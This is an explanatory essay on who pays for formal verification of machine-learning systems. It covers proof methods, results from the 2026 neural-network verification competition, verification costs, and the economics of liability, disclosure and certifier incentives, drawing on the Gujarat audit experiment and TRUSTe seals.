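# Who Pays for Formal Assurance of Machine-Learning Systems, and Why

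## What formal assurance of a learned component is, and what it costs

Formal assurance of a machine-learning system is an argument for the system's safety or reliability that rests at least partly on mathematical proof. The argument concerns a learned component, which is a part, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the component must or must not do. The next step is formal verification, a computer-checked proof that the component meets the specification for every input in a stated range. The method comes from ordinary software and chip design, where it has been used for decades. Its use on neural networks is much newer, and researchers have held a yearly competition since 2020 to compare their tools.

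Proof costs money, and much of the benefit of a safer system goes to people other than its buyer, such as patients, passengers and pedestrians. Without outside pressure, a company may therefore buy less proof than others would like. Courts, insurers, certification bodies and large customers can all change the company's incentives, but what they get depends on the kind of assurance it buys, and "verified" can refer to several kinds.

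### Four things a buyer may get

A proof about the network itself treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function f. The property to be proved usually has the form "if the input x lies in a set D_in, then f(x) lies in a set D_out" (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Perhaps the best-known property of this form is adversarial robustness, which requires the network to give every input within a small distance ε of a particular input c, such as a photograph, the same label as it gives c.

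Engineers can also leave the network alone and prove something about the ordinary code around it. Suppose a network controls a pump, and a short conventional program, called a monitor, checks the pressure and closes a valve when it exceeds a set limit, whatever the network outputs. A proof about the monitor and the valve logic then holds for any network, even a badly trained one. But the proof depends on a model of how fast pressure can rise, and a monitor that closes the valve too readily loses the performance the network was meant to provide.

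Many safety claims need a proof about the whole system, a proof about the network, and a translation that links the two. Daggitt (2025), a computer scientist, describes the steps in a lecture. To show that a car stays in its lane, for example, one finds a property of the controller in physical terms (distances, angles) and proves that any controller with that property keeps the car in its lane. One then translates the property into a statement about the network's raw numerical inputs and outputs, and proves that statement for the actual network. Proof assistants, which are programs for writing long proofs and checking them by computer, suit the reasoning about the car. They are poorly suited to the network, and Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that merely writing the network down in a proof assistant may crash the program.

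Customers can also buy a check of each output. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes such a product, a pipeline of language-model agents that writes Python programs on request. It attaches a certificate to each component that it can verify in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and labels the rest as unverified. The guarantee covers the individual program, not the model that wrote it. The model may fail nine times in ten, in which case the customer pays for the retries. The approach works only where a machine can decide whether an answer is right, which is true of much code but very little medical advice.

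Finally, in an audit, an outside assessor compares a company's practices with a standard: how it handles training data, what tests it ran, who approves a release, and what happens after an incident. An audit can catch neglect that a formal proof would not reveal. But its technical evidence consists mostly of tests, so it cannot rule out a bad output on an input that nobody tried. According to a table in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026), tests produce concrete counterexamples but cannot show the absence of bugs, while formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs but requires a lot of modelling work.

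### A proof small enough to do by hand

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and one output:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

ReLU, the commonest building block in the networks that verifiers handle, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The specification is that y must be positive whenever a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing would mean trying pairs of values. Interval bounds deal with all the pairs at once:

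- a + b lies in [1.3, 1.7], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- a − b lies in [0.3, 0.7], and ReLU leaves that unchanged too.
- y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

So y is always positive, and the proof is complete. The bound is sound, meaning that it includes every value the network can produce, but it is loose. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged here, so y is 2b, and its true range is [0.8, 1.2]. The bound is loose because the lower bound combines the smallest a + b, which needs a = 0.9, with the largest a − b, which needs a = 1.1, and a cannot have both values at once.

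The loose lower bound of 0.6 was enough to prove that y is positive. If the specification had required y to be at least 0.75, that bound would neither prove the claim nor supply a counterexample, so a verifier would split the problem into smaller ones. Repeating the arithmetic on each half of a's range gives [0.7, 1.3] both times. Splitting the range into quarters gives a lower bound of at least 0.75 on every piece, which proves the claim. Splitting b instead would not have helped, because the piece where b runs from 0.4 to 0.5 still has a lower bound of 0.6. Choosing what to split is a large part of designing a modern verifier.

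Verifiers also split on the ReLUs. If a ranges from 0.4 to 1.1, a − b can now be negative or positive, so the second ReLU may be off or on. If it is on, y = 2b; if it is off, y = a + b. Each case is linear and easy to check, but two undecided ReLUs make four cases, ten make 1,024, and 300, a small network by modern standards, make about 10^90. The standard remedy, branch and bound, computes a bound for each case, discards the cases that the bound settles and splits only the others. This often leaves almost all of the 10^90 cases unvisited, but no known method guarantees that it will. Manino and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

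This trade-off occurs throughout the field. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues divide the methods into complete ones, which give precise verdicts but scale poorly, and incomplete ones, which scale well but raise false alarms. The interval calculation above is incomplete, but enough splitting on the ReLUs makes it complete at the expense of speed.

### What testing cannot reach

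Testing is cheaper than proof and good enough for failures that occur often, but it takes too long for very rare ones. If failures arrive at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives an r of about 3/n. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 333 hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours with the same confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would reduce that to 340 years, provided that nobody changed the software in the meantime.

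Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such reliability cannot feasibly be quantified. They found that even reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as testers find and fix bugs, do not remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise held that the reliability levels one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Ashmore partly disagreed. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) showed that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though Ashmore thought it unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also worried that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss the chance to reduce risk where it actually lies.

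A proof avoids this arithmetic because it does not rely on sampling, but it does not yield a failure rate. The proof that y is positive holds only inside a box, and how often a reaches 1.2 in operation has to be measured. The two kinds of evidence complement each other here. Suppose the component is provably safe inside its box and a monitor logs every departure from it. Showing that departures are rarer than one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of operation without one, which a modest fleet can manage in a year. For the failures that the specification describes, the proof therefore makes an otherwise impossible test practical.

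### What verifiers could do in 2026

The best public evidence on the tools comes from the competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eleven teams entered 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight teams a year earlier, one of which withdrew. The latest round had 30 benchmarks, covering image classifiers, controllers for drones and taxiing aircraft, power-grid predictions, malware detection, database indexes and sentence filters. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Each query consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a right answer, whether proof or counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one.

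The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refinement of the interval method that carries linear expressions through the network instead of bare numbers. (On the toy network it would notice that a cancels out, and arrive at [0.8, 1.2] directly.) It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its record on six of the benchmarks shows how uneven that average is:

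| Task of the network | Parameters | Queries | Proofs | Counter­examples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predict power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classify images (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
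| Classify images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool handled the largest network easily, partly because some of the queries about it let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models, are about two thousand times smaller, yet the tool failed to settle more than a third of the queries about them. Their proposers had already made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard type of layer to make verification easier. Tools have improved on older problems, and three of them settled all 186 queries about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, including some that originally took days.

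Proposers choose networks and time limits with the tools in mind, and entrants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in industrial use. One of the new benchmarks gives a better idea of how much accuracy is given up for provability. Its image classifiers were specially trained to be easy to verify. At a perturbation of 2/255 per pixel, the best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness for 66%. At 8/255, the figures fell to about 57% and 35%. A buyer who wants strong guarantees from an image classifier may have to accept a less accurate one.

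The verifier itself can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of them, an unfinished entry with a late bug, did so 955 times. The winner did so once, on a benchmark that its own team had designed with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the winner reported 123. ACT kept its points because no other tool found a counterexample. But the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most queries that have counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. For now, "verified" often means only that one complicated program reported success. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

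A correct proof about a network may not hold for the product, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the product runs on rounded floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of x / (|x| + 1), a common replacement for S-shaped (sigmoid) functions that take more computing. In exact arithmetic, this function always rises as x rises. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for an x about three millionths larger, so the running code violates a correct proof that the function never falls. Such errors can compound from layer to layer, enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

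The competition's organisers handle this by running every counterexample on one fixed software version, and they concede that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation. One entrant, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifying the network's actual code would be more thorough. Manino and colleagues tried eight leading software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

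### What it costs

For ordinary software, the classic figure comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 435 lines of code per expert per year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) records that CompCert, a verified compiler, needed proofs eight times as long as the compiler itself. Because verification took so much work, only a few buyers ever considered it.

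The cost of formal assurance is now falling fast. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof they invent and the model can try again. Two results from the following year support this. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in work with the formal-methods company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

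In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) counts 180 million lines of proof for 239 test entry points, the small programs through which testers feed data into a library. The average proof is therefore nearly four times as long as the entire seL4 proof. When no human writes or reads the lines, a proof's length no longer measures its cost.

The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the October proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover only inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux.

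More importantly, both concern ordinary code. A program consists of functions and variables that mean something, and a proof can follow that structure piece by piece. A neural network, as Daggitt puts it, has "no semantically meaningful subcomponents". A network proof mostly takes computer time to search through cases, and a language model that writes fluent proofs does not reduce the number of cases below 10^90. So the savings should be mainly in the neighbouring products: proofs about monitors and other surrounding code, and checks on generated programs.

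Building the verifier is also part of the cost. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it beat tools with years of research behind them. If that is typical, the verifier will soon be a small part of the cost, and the rest will be computing, the specialists who decide what to prove, and repeated verification. Dolcetti and colleagues call verification a one-time step that need not be repeated unless the model changes, but companies that retrain every month would have to repeat it every month.

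The funding of the 2026 competition hints at who has been paying so far. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, and SafeIntelligence, a verification start-up, paid for its computing. The research behind it drew on grants from the US Air Force, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. None of these funders is a customer with a product to certify.

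### A proof covers only what someone wrote down

The hardest part of formal assurance is specifying what people want, and cheaper proofs don't make that easier. A checker can establish that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification is what anybody wanted. For example, the definition of adversarial robustness given earlier requires a network to give c and everything near c the same label, but it doesn't require that label to be correct. A network that labels a stop sign and every similar picture as a speed limit satisfies the definition.

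It also applies to only one input, c. The traffic-sign benchmark used three photographs for each of three networks and five sizes of disturbance for each photograph, for a total of 45 queries. None ended in a proof, and even if all of them had, a carmaker would have learned only about nine photographs. The disturbance was a small independent change to each pixel, which is easy to write as a formula but doesn't much resemble rain, glare or a sticker.

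The sentence filter shows how a formal property can cover less than the requirement behind it. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, so ideally a proof would show that a chatbot recognises the question in any wording. The benchmark's proposers took known wordings, generated paraphrases and used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of paraphrases. The proof must show that a 4,000-parameter network puts every point in each box in the right class. No proof covers whether a new user's wording falls inside any of the boxes, which depends on the language model that produced the numbers. Even this narrower property failed in 662 of 1,080 cases.

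Specifications can also be vacuous. A rule of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B" is true of every program when no input satisfies A, so an automated prover will report success. Emergence AI built a check into its pipeline to reject such verifications. The check catches the blatant cases, but it cannot catch a rule that does apply and omits something, such as the temperature at which the pump's pressure sensor stops working.

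Dolcetti and colleagues observe that with generative models it is harder even to identify the properties to verify. "Positive whenever a is between 0.9 and 1.1" is already a specification, but someone has to turn "helpful and not misleading" into a formula before any of the methods above can be applied.

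## When assurance is worth buying, and for whom

Assurance can pay for itself in two ways. The buyer loses less money to accidents, and it may win sales that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A company that looks only at its own accounts should buy when

fall in the losses it bears itself + extra profit from sales > cost of the assurance

Losses that fall on other people appear nowhere in this rule, however large they are.

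Suppose a company sells delivery drones. Verifying the neural network that detects obstacles costs $300,000 a year, because the company keeps retraining the network and has to repeat the proof. Verification cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%, which reduces expected losses by $500,000 a year. The net gain to society is $200,000 a year, but the company itself may not gain, because it pays for only part of the damage. Its share depends on the courts' standard of care and on how much money it has.

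| Decision-maker | Fall in own expected losses | Extra profit | Total gain | Buys at $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500,000 | – | $500,000 | Yes |
| Maker that bears 40% of losses | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| The same maker, offered a contract that requires verification | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| Maker with only $10 million to lose | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | No |
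| The same poorer maker, offered the contract | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | No |

Without the contract, a maker would have to bear at least 60% of the losses, or $30 million of a $50 million accident, before verification was worth buying. The maker with $10 million is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so a $50 million accident costs it no more than a $10 million one.

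The contract makes buying assurance worthwhile for the 40% maker, which here is the right result for everyone. But makers win sales by providing whatever the customer asks to see, so a certificate that made no drone safer would also satisfy the buyer's rule if it brought in more than $300,000 of profit.

An insurance discount is not an additional gain. Once the maker insures its 40% share, the insurer bears that loss, and verification can help the maker only by lowering its premium. The maker saves roughly the same $200,000 if the premium reflects the improvement, and nothing if the insurer charges every drone maker the same rate.

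Verification also has to be worth more than the next best use of the money. Suppose $50,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.2%, saving society an expected $400,000. Adding verification would then lower the chance to 1%, saving another $100,000, but it would still cost $300,000, so nobody should buy it. Verification is worth its price for failures too rare for testing to find. The probability of those failures is also the hardest to estimate, so a real buyer would have to guess at the 2% and the 1%.

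Assurance is easier to justify for a larger fleet, because the proof costs the same however many drones use the detector, while the expected number of accidents grows with the fleet. With ten times as many drones, the 40% maker would gain about $2 million a year and would readily buy the proof. The natural buyers are therefore companies with large fleets and suppliers whose component goes into many products.

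Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* applies similar reasoning to blockchain software. Nethermind sells such proofs and acknowledges its interest, but concedes that for most software a proof costs more than removing the uncertainty is worth. It makes an exception for shared infrastructure, where one flaw affects everything built on top. By its estimate, faulty code accounted for $500–700 million of the roughly $3.5 billion lost across the industry in 2025, while spending on formal verification probably came to less than $100 million a year. Whether anyone should spend more depends on how much loss the next dollar of verification would prevent and whether the teams that pay for proofs are the ones who lose the money, neither of which can be determined from these totals.

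### Why deployers verify too little

The drone maker's accounts leave out another benefit. A company that verifies a system works out which properties matter and builds tools for proving them, and its competitors can often copy the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this into a model of companies that deploy AI agents. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own verification and captures "only a sliver" of the benefit to society. It chooses its effort v so that

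κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L × ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more verification effort. The right side is the harm that effort prevents, multiplied by ϑ, the fraction of the harm the deployer has to pay for. The harm prevented depends on the amount of AI work in use (L), how far that work departs from what people intended (1 − τ), and how much extra effort raises the share of work that someone has verified (∂s/∂V). A planner who cared about everybody would set ϑ at 1. Because each further unit of effort costs more than the last, any smaller ϑ leads to less verification.

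If effort v costs v²/2 and every unit saves society the same amount M, the ideal level of effort is M, but a deployer that bears a share ϑ of the losses chooses ϑM. With ϑ at 0.4, deployers make 40% of the ideal effort, and society gets 64% of the possible net benefit. The drone maker also bears 40% of the losses but buys no assurance, because it can't buy part of a proof about its detector. When assurance can only be bought in large units, a company that bears a modest share of the losses may fall much further short of the ideal than the formula suggests.

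If ϑ is below 1, deployers do too little. The remedy is less clear, because ϑ combines harm to outsiders with help to competitors. Even if a court made a drone maker pay for every injury its drones cause, the maker would still earn nothing from the specifications and tools that its rivals copy. Catalini and colleagues recommend both stricter liability and treating verification infrastructure as a public good, although in their formula full liability would be enough by itself. They also assume so many deployers that none can noticeably change the total effort V. Strictly, this implies that a selfish deployer would contribute nothing to V, whatever the value of ϑ.

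The paper's larger claim is that verification will fall ever further behind automation because checking takes human time. The cost of checking a task is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and S is the stock of human experience. Computing power makes AI work cheaper but is not in this formula. Meanwhile, AI takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience, which reduces S, and halving S doubles the cost of checking.

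Even within the paper, the effect of experience is uncertain. In an extension, if experts' wages rise more than in proportion to their experience, a more experienced workforce makes checking more expensive. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate which case is closer to the truth.

For formal proof, the human bottleneck is writing the specification. A computer checks the proof, so the delay t is however long the checker runs. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs among the cases where checking is easy, and the machine-written proofs about 123 software libraries in October 2026 suggest that this class is growing quickly. In their paper, a company can safely use AI on a task that nobody could fully specify, provided that someone can check the result. Formal verification doesn't allow this, because it needs a specification to check the result against.

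Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI. If both miss the same errors, the reported rate of verification rises while the real quality falls. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for such correlated errors but do not measure it. The worry applies to one language model grading another's essay, but much less to a proof checker, which is a fixed program that learned nothing from the model's training data. The worry applies again if the same model writes both the specification and the proof.

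Catalini and colleagues conclude that without liability, verification budgets fall to the minimum. The main thing missing from their argument is customers. In the drone example, the maker with a contract bought verification partly for the sake of sales, and would have bought it without any liability if the contract had been large enough. Their conclusion holds only if customers will not pay extra for verified work. The reason they give for expecting this is that buyers may be unable to tell verified work from the rest.

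### When customers cannot tell good from bad

Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons". Suppose that half of all drones are sound and half are poor. A sound drone costs $8,000 to make and is worth $10,000 to customers, while a poor one costs $3,000 and is worth $4,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. That is less than a sound drone costs to make, so the makers of sound drones leave the market. Customers know that only poor drones remain and will pay at most $4,000 for one, though they would gladly pay $9,000 for a drone they knew to be sound.

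Makers of good products therefore have a strong reason to prove their quality. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can disclose facts that buyers can check, nearly all of them may end up doing so. Suppose there are four grades of drone, worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000. If every seller keeps quiet, customers pay the average, $7,000, so the sellers of the two best grades disclose theirs. The average of the remaining grades is $5,000, so the seller of the $6,000 drone gains by disclosing too. Only the seller of the worst grade stays silent, and customers correctly infer that its drone is worth $4,000. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI products, nobody would need to require verification, because customers would take a missing proof as a sign of a poor product.

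Voluntary disclosure often fails, and the simplest reason is cost. If disclosure requires a $1,500 test, the seller of the $6,000 drone would net $4,500 by testing and $5,000 by staying silent, when buyers know only that the drone is one of the two lowest grades. The seller therefore doesn't test. When proof costs $300,000 a year, a customer can infer very little from its absence.

Unravelling also fails when some sellers don't know the quality of their own product, as Dye showed in 1985. Customers then can't tell a seller who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. This fits learned components well. A drone maker that has never run a verifier on its detector can truthfully report that it knows of no violation, so it has some reason not to run one.

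A certifier that has to make money may not fix this. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) shows that the certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality, which lets bad sellers hide among uninformed ones. A regulator who wanted to inform the market as fully as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and buyers would then have more reason to doubt a seller who showed no result. This is a problem for formal verification, which is about as precise as a test can be. Customers might learn more from a cheap robustness check that nearly every maker ran than from a rigorous proof that only two makers could afford.

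The certifier's choice of pass mark raises a similar problem. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), Lizzeri found that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. The four grades of drone show why. If the certifier passes only the best grade, certified drones sell for $10,000 and the others for their average of $6,000, so a certificate is worth $4,000. If it passes the best two, the prices are $9,000 and $5,000, and if it passes the best three, $8,000 and $4,000. The certificate is worth $4,000 in each case, so the certifier earns most, $12,000, by passing three sellers. Customers then learn only which drone is the worst. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

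Letting sellers design the tests doesn't help much. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who don't initially know their own quality and who choose which test to run and whether to publish the result. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market too, and a planner could improve it by raising the pass mark.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026), the newest work in this line, distinguishes two kinds of information that earlier models mostly treated one at a time. A seller has only a rough idea of its own quality. A certifier can get the seller to reveal what it believes, and can also run tests that tell even the seller something new. A profit-maximising monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal all their beliefs but limits its testing.

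A certifier can get sellers to reveal how confident they are without testing anything. It offers the same empty certificate at many different prices, and customers infer from a high price that the seller is confident. Selling informative tests has a drawback for the certifier even if they cost nothing to run, because confident sellers gain more from them than doubtful sellers do. If the certifier sells these tests to doubtful sellers at a price they will accept, it has to give confident sellers a better deal to keep them from switching to that offer. In Celik and Strausz's worked example, the market creates a surplus of 1/4 without a certifier and would create 1/2 if quality were fully known. The profit-maximising certifier raises the surplus to 1/3 without running any informative tests.

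A drone customer would then learn how sure the maker is of its detector, but not whether the detector works. Running a verifier is a real test in this sense, because the maker does not know the answer in advance. The result assumes a monopolist who charges the same price whatever the outcome, and the market for verifying neural networks is too young to have taken that form. Still, the result suggests that rules requiring companies to disclose what they already know would do less good than rules or subsidies that get new tests done.

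### Whether the seller or the customer should pay

Sellers and buyers both have reasons to hire a certifier. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares seller-paid and buyer-paid certification in a market like Akerlof's and finds that the market works better when the seller pays.

When the seller pays, certification is a signal. Suppose the test costs $1,500. The maker of a sound drone buys it, sells at $10,000 and keeps $500 after production costs. The maker of a poor drone would fail, so it doesn't buy the test. Customers infer that a drone without a certificate is poor, so they learn the quality of every drone although only half of the makers were tested.

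When the customer pays, certification is an inspection, and she learns nothing from it unless she buys it. If customers always inspected, no maker of poor drones would dare to charge the high price. Inspection would then be a waste of money, so customers would stop, and makers of poor drones would go back to charging the high price. The market settles into a mixture in which some of these makers charge it and some customers inspect. The certifier sells the most inspections when customers are most in doubt, so it sets its price to keep them in doubt. A certifier earns more by selling to sellers, which may be why most do. Stahl and Strausz find that customer-paid certification can still be better for society if someone subsidises it and offers it below cost.

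A seller may be able to do without a certifier by promising to pay if its product fails. The promise is cheaper for a maker whose products seldom fail, so it carries information, but only up to the amount a customer could actually collect. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models such pledges for professional firms that use AI and need staff who can catch its mistakes. Bauer, who works at a compliance company, finds that a large insurance policy makes a small firm's bigger promise credible only if the insurer inspects the firm. Leaving aside the insurer's mark-up, the range of jobs over which a pledge separates good firms from bad is proportional to W + qK, where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, and q is the chance that an inspection reveals the truth. If a firm has $10 million of its own and $40 million from an insurer that never inspects, its pledge is only as informative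 as one backed by $10 million. If inspections reveal the truth a quarter of the time, that rises to $20 million. The benefit goes largely to the firm's clients, who pay the insurer nothing for it, so the insurer has too little reason to inspect.

### Assessors paid by those they judge

The case for letting the seller pay assumes an honest certifier. Stahl and Strausz call certifier capture a primary concern but deliberately leave it out of their model. The best evidence on what happens when certifiers can be captured comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

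Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses the auditor and pays for the work. On paper the safeguards were strict: the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years, with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

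- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, when an honest audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

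Under the old rules, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. At 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements, so plants were paying for a report rather than for accurate readings.

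The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered, although other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The plants also had good reason to care what the reports contained, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved less under a regulator that never acted. The design also depended on a quantity that a second engineer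 could measure again, and an audit of how a company handles its training data or approves a release offers few of these.

In the 2000s, many websites voluntarily displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used data from SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board he sat, to compare certified sites with uncertified ones. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to measure the resulting junk mail, and installed the sites' downloadable programs to check for spyware. Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 uncertified sites. The difference persisted after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and looked only at those with sign-up forms or downloads.

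The TRUSTe seal suffered from adverse selection because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from it, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, against 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. If customers took years to notice the decline, that would explain why the seal kept its commercial value.

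TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version circulated. It replied that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because they describe the certification process and he measured the sites. A better defence would have been that TRUSTe never promised what he tested, since its rules covered privacy policies and did not forbid adware or large volumes of email, though customers seem to have read the seal as a sign that a website was safe.

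A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required sites to join a local Better Business Bureau and examined their applications in detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few failures, Edelman could not establish that the seal indicated a more trustworthy site, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate suggested the opposite. There was still no significant sign of the adverse selection found at TRUSTe. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued 631 certificates in all, and then closed the programme to newcomers. TRUSTe, which was more lenient, had more customers and lasted longer.

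Proposals for assessing AI systems often rely on the assessor being an outsider. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a careful procedure of interviews, scoring tables and a standard report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They prefer third parties to limit conflicts of interest, and define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Every auditor in Gujarat would have met that definition, but their behaviour depended on who chose them, who paid them, and whether anyone repeated their measurements.

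### What changes when anyone can recheck

An auditor in Gujarat could sell a false reading because exposing it took another trip to the factory. A machine-checkable proof removes most of that opportunity. Anyone who has the proof, the specification and the program can run the checker again with some computer time, so every job can be rechecked, as one reading in five was in the experiment. An assessor paid by the seller cannot make an invalid proof pass a sound checker, so it hardly matters who pays for this part of the work.

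The customer needs to know that the proof concerns the product she received. Stahl and Strausz mention that Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester with state support, used to order its samples from manufacturers. It began buying them in stores after finding that manufacturers had tampered with the samples. Nethermind guards against the same problem in software by tying each proof to one compiled program, which the customer can match against her copy with a digital fingerprint.

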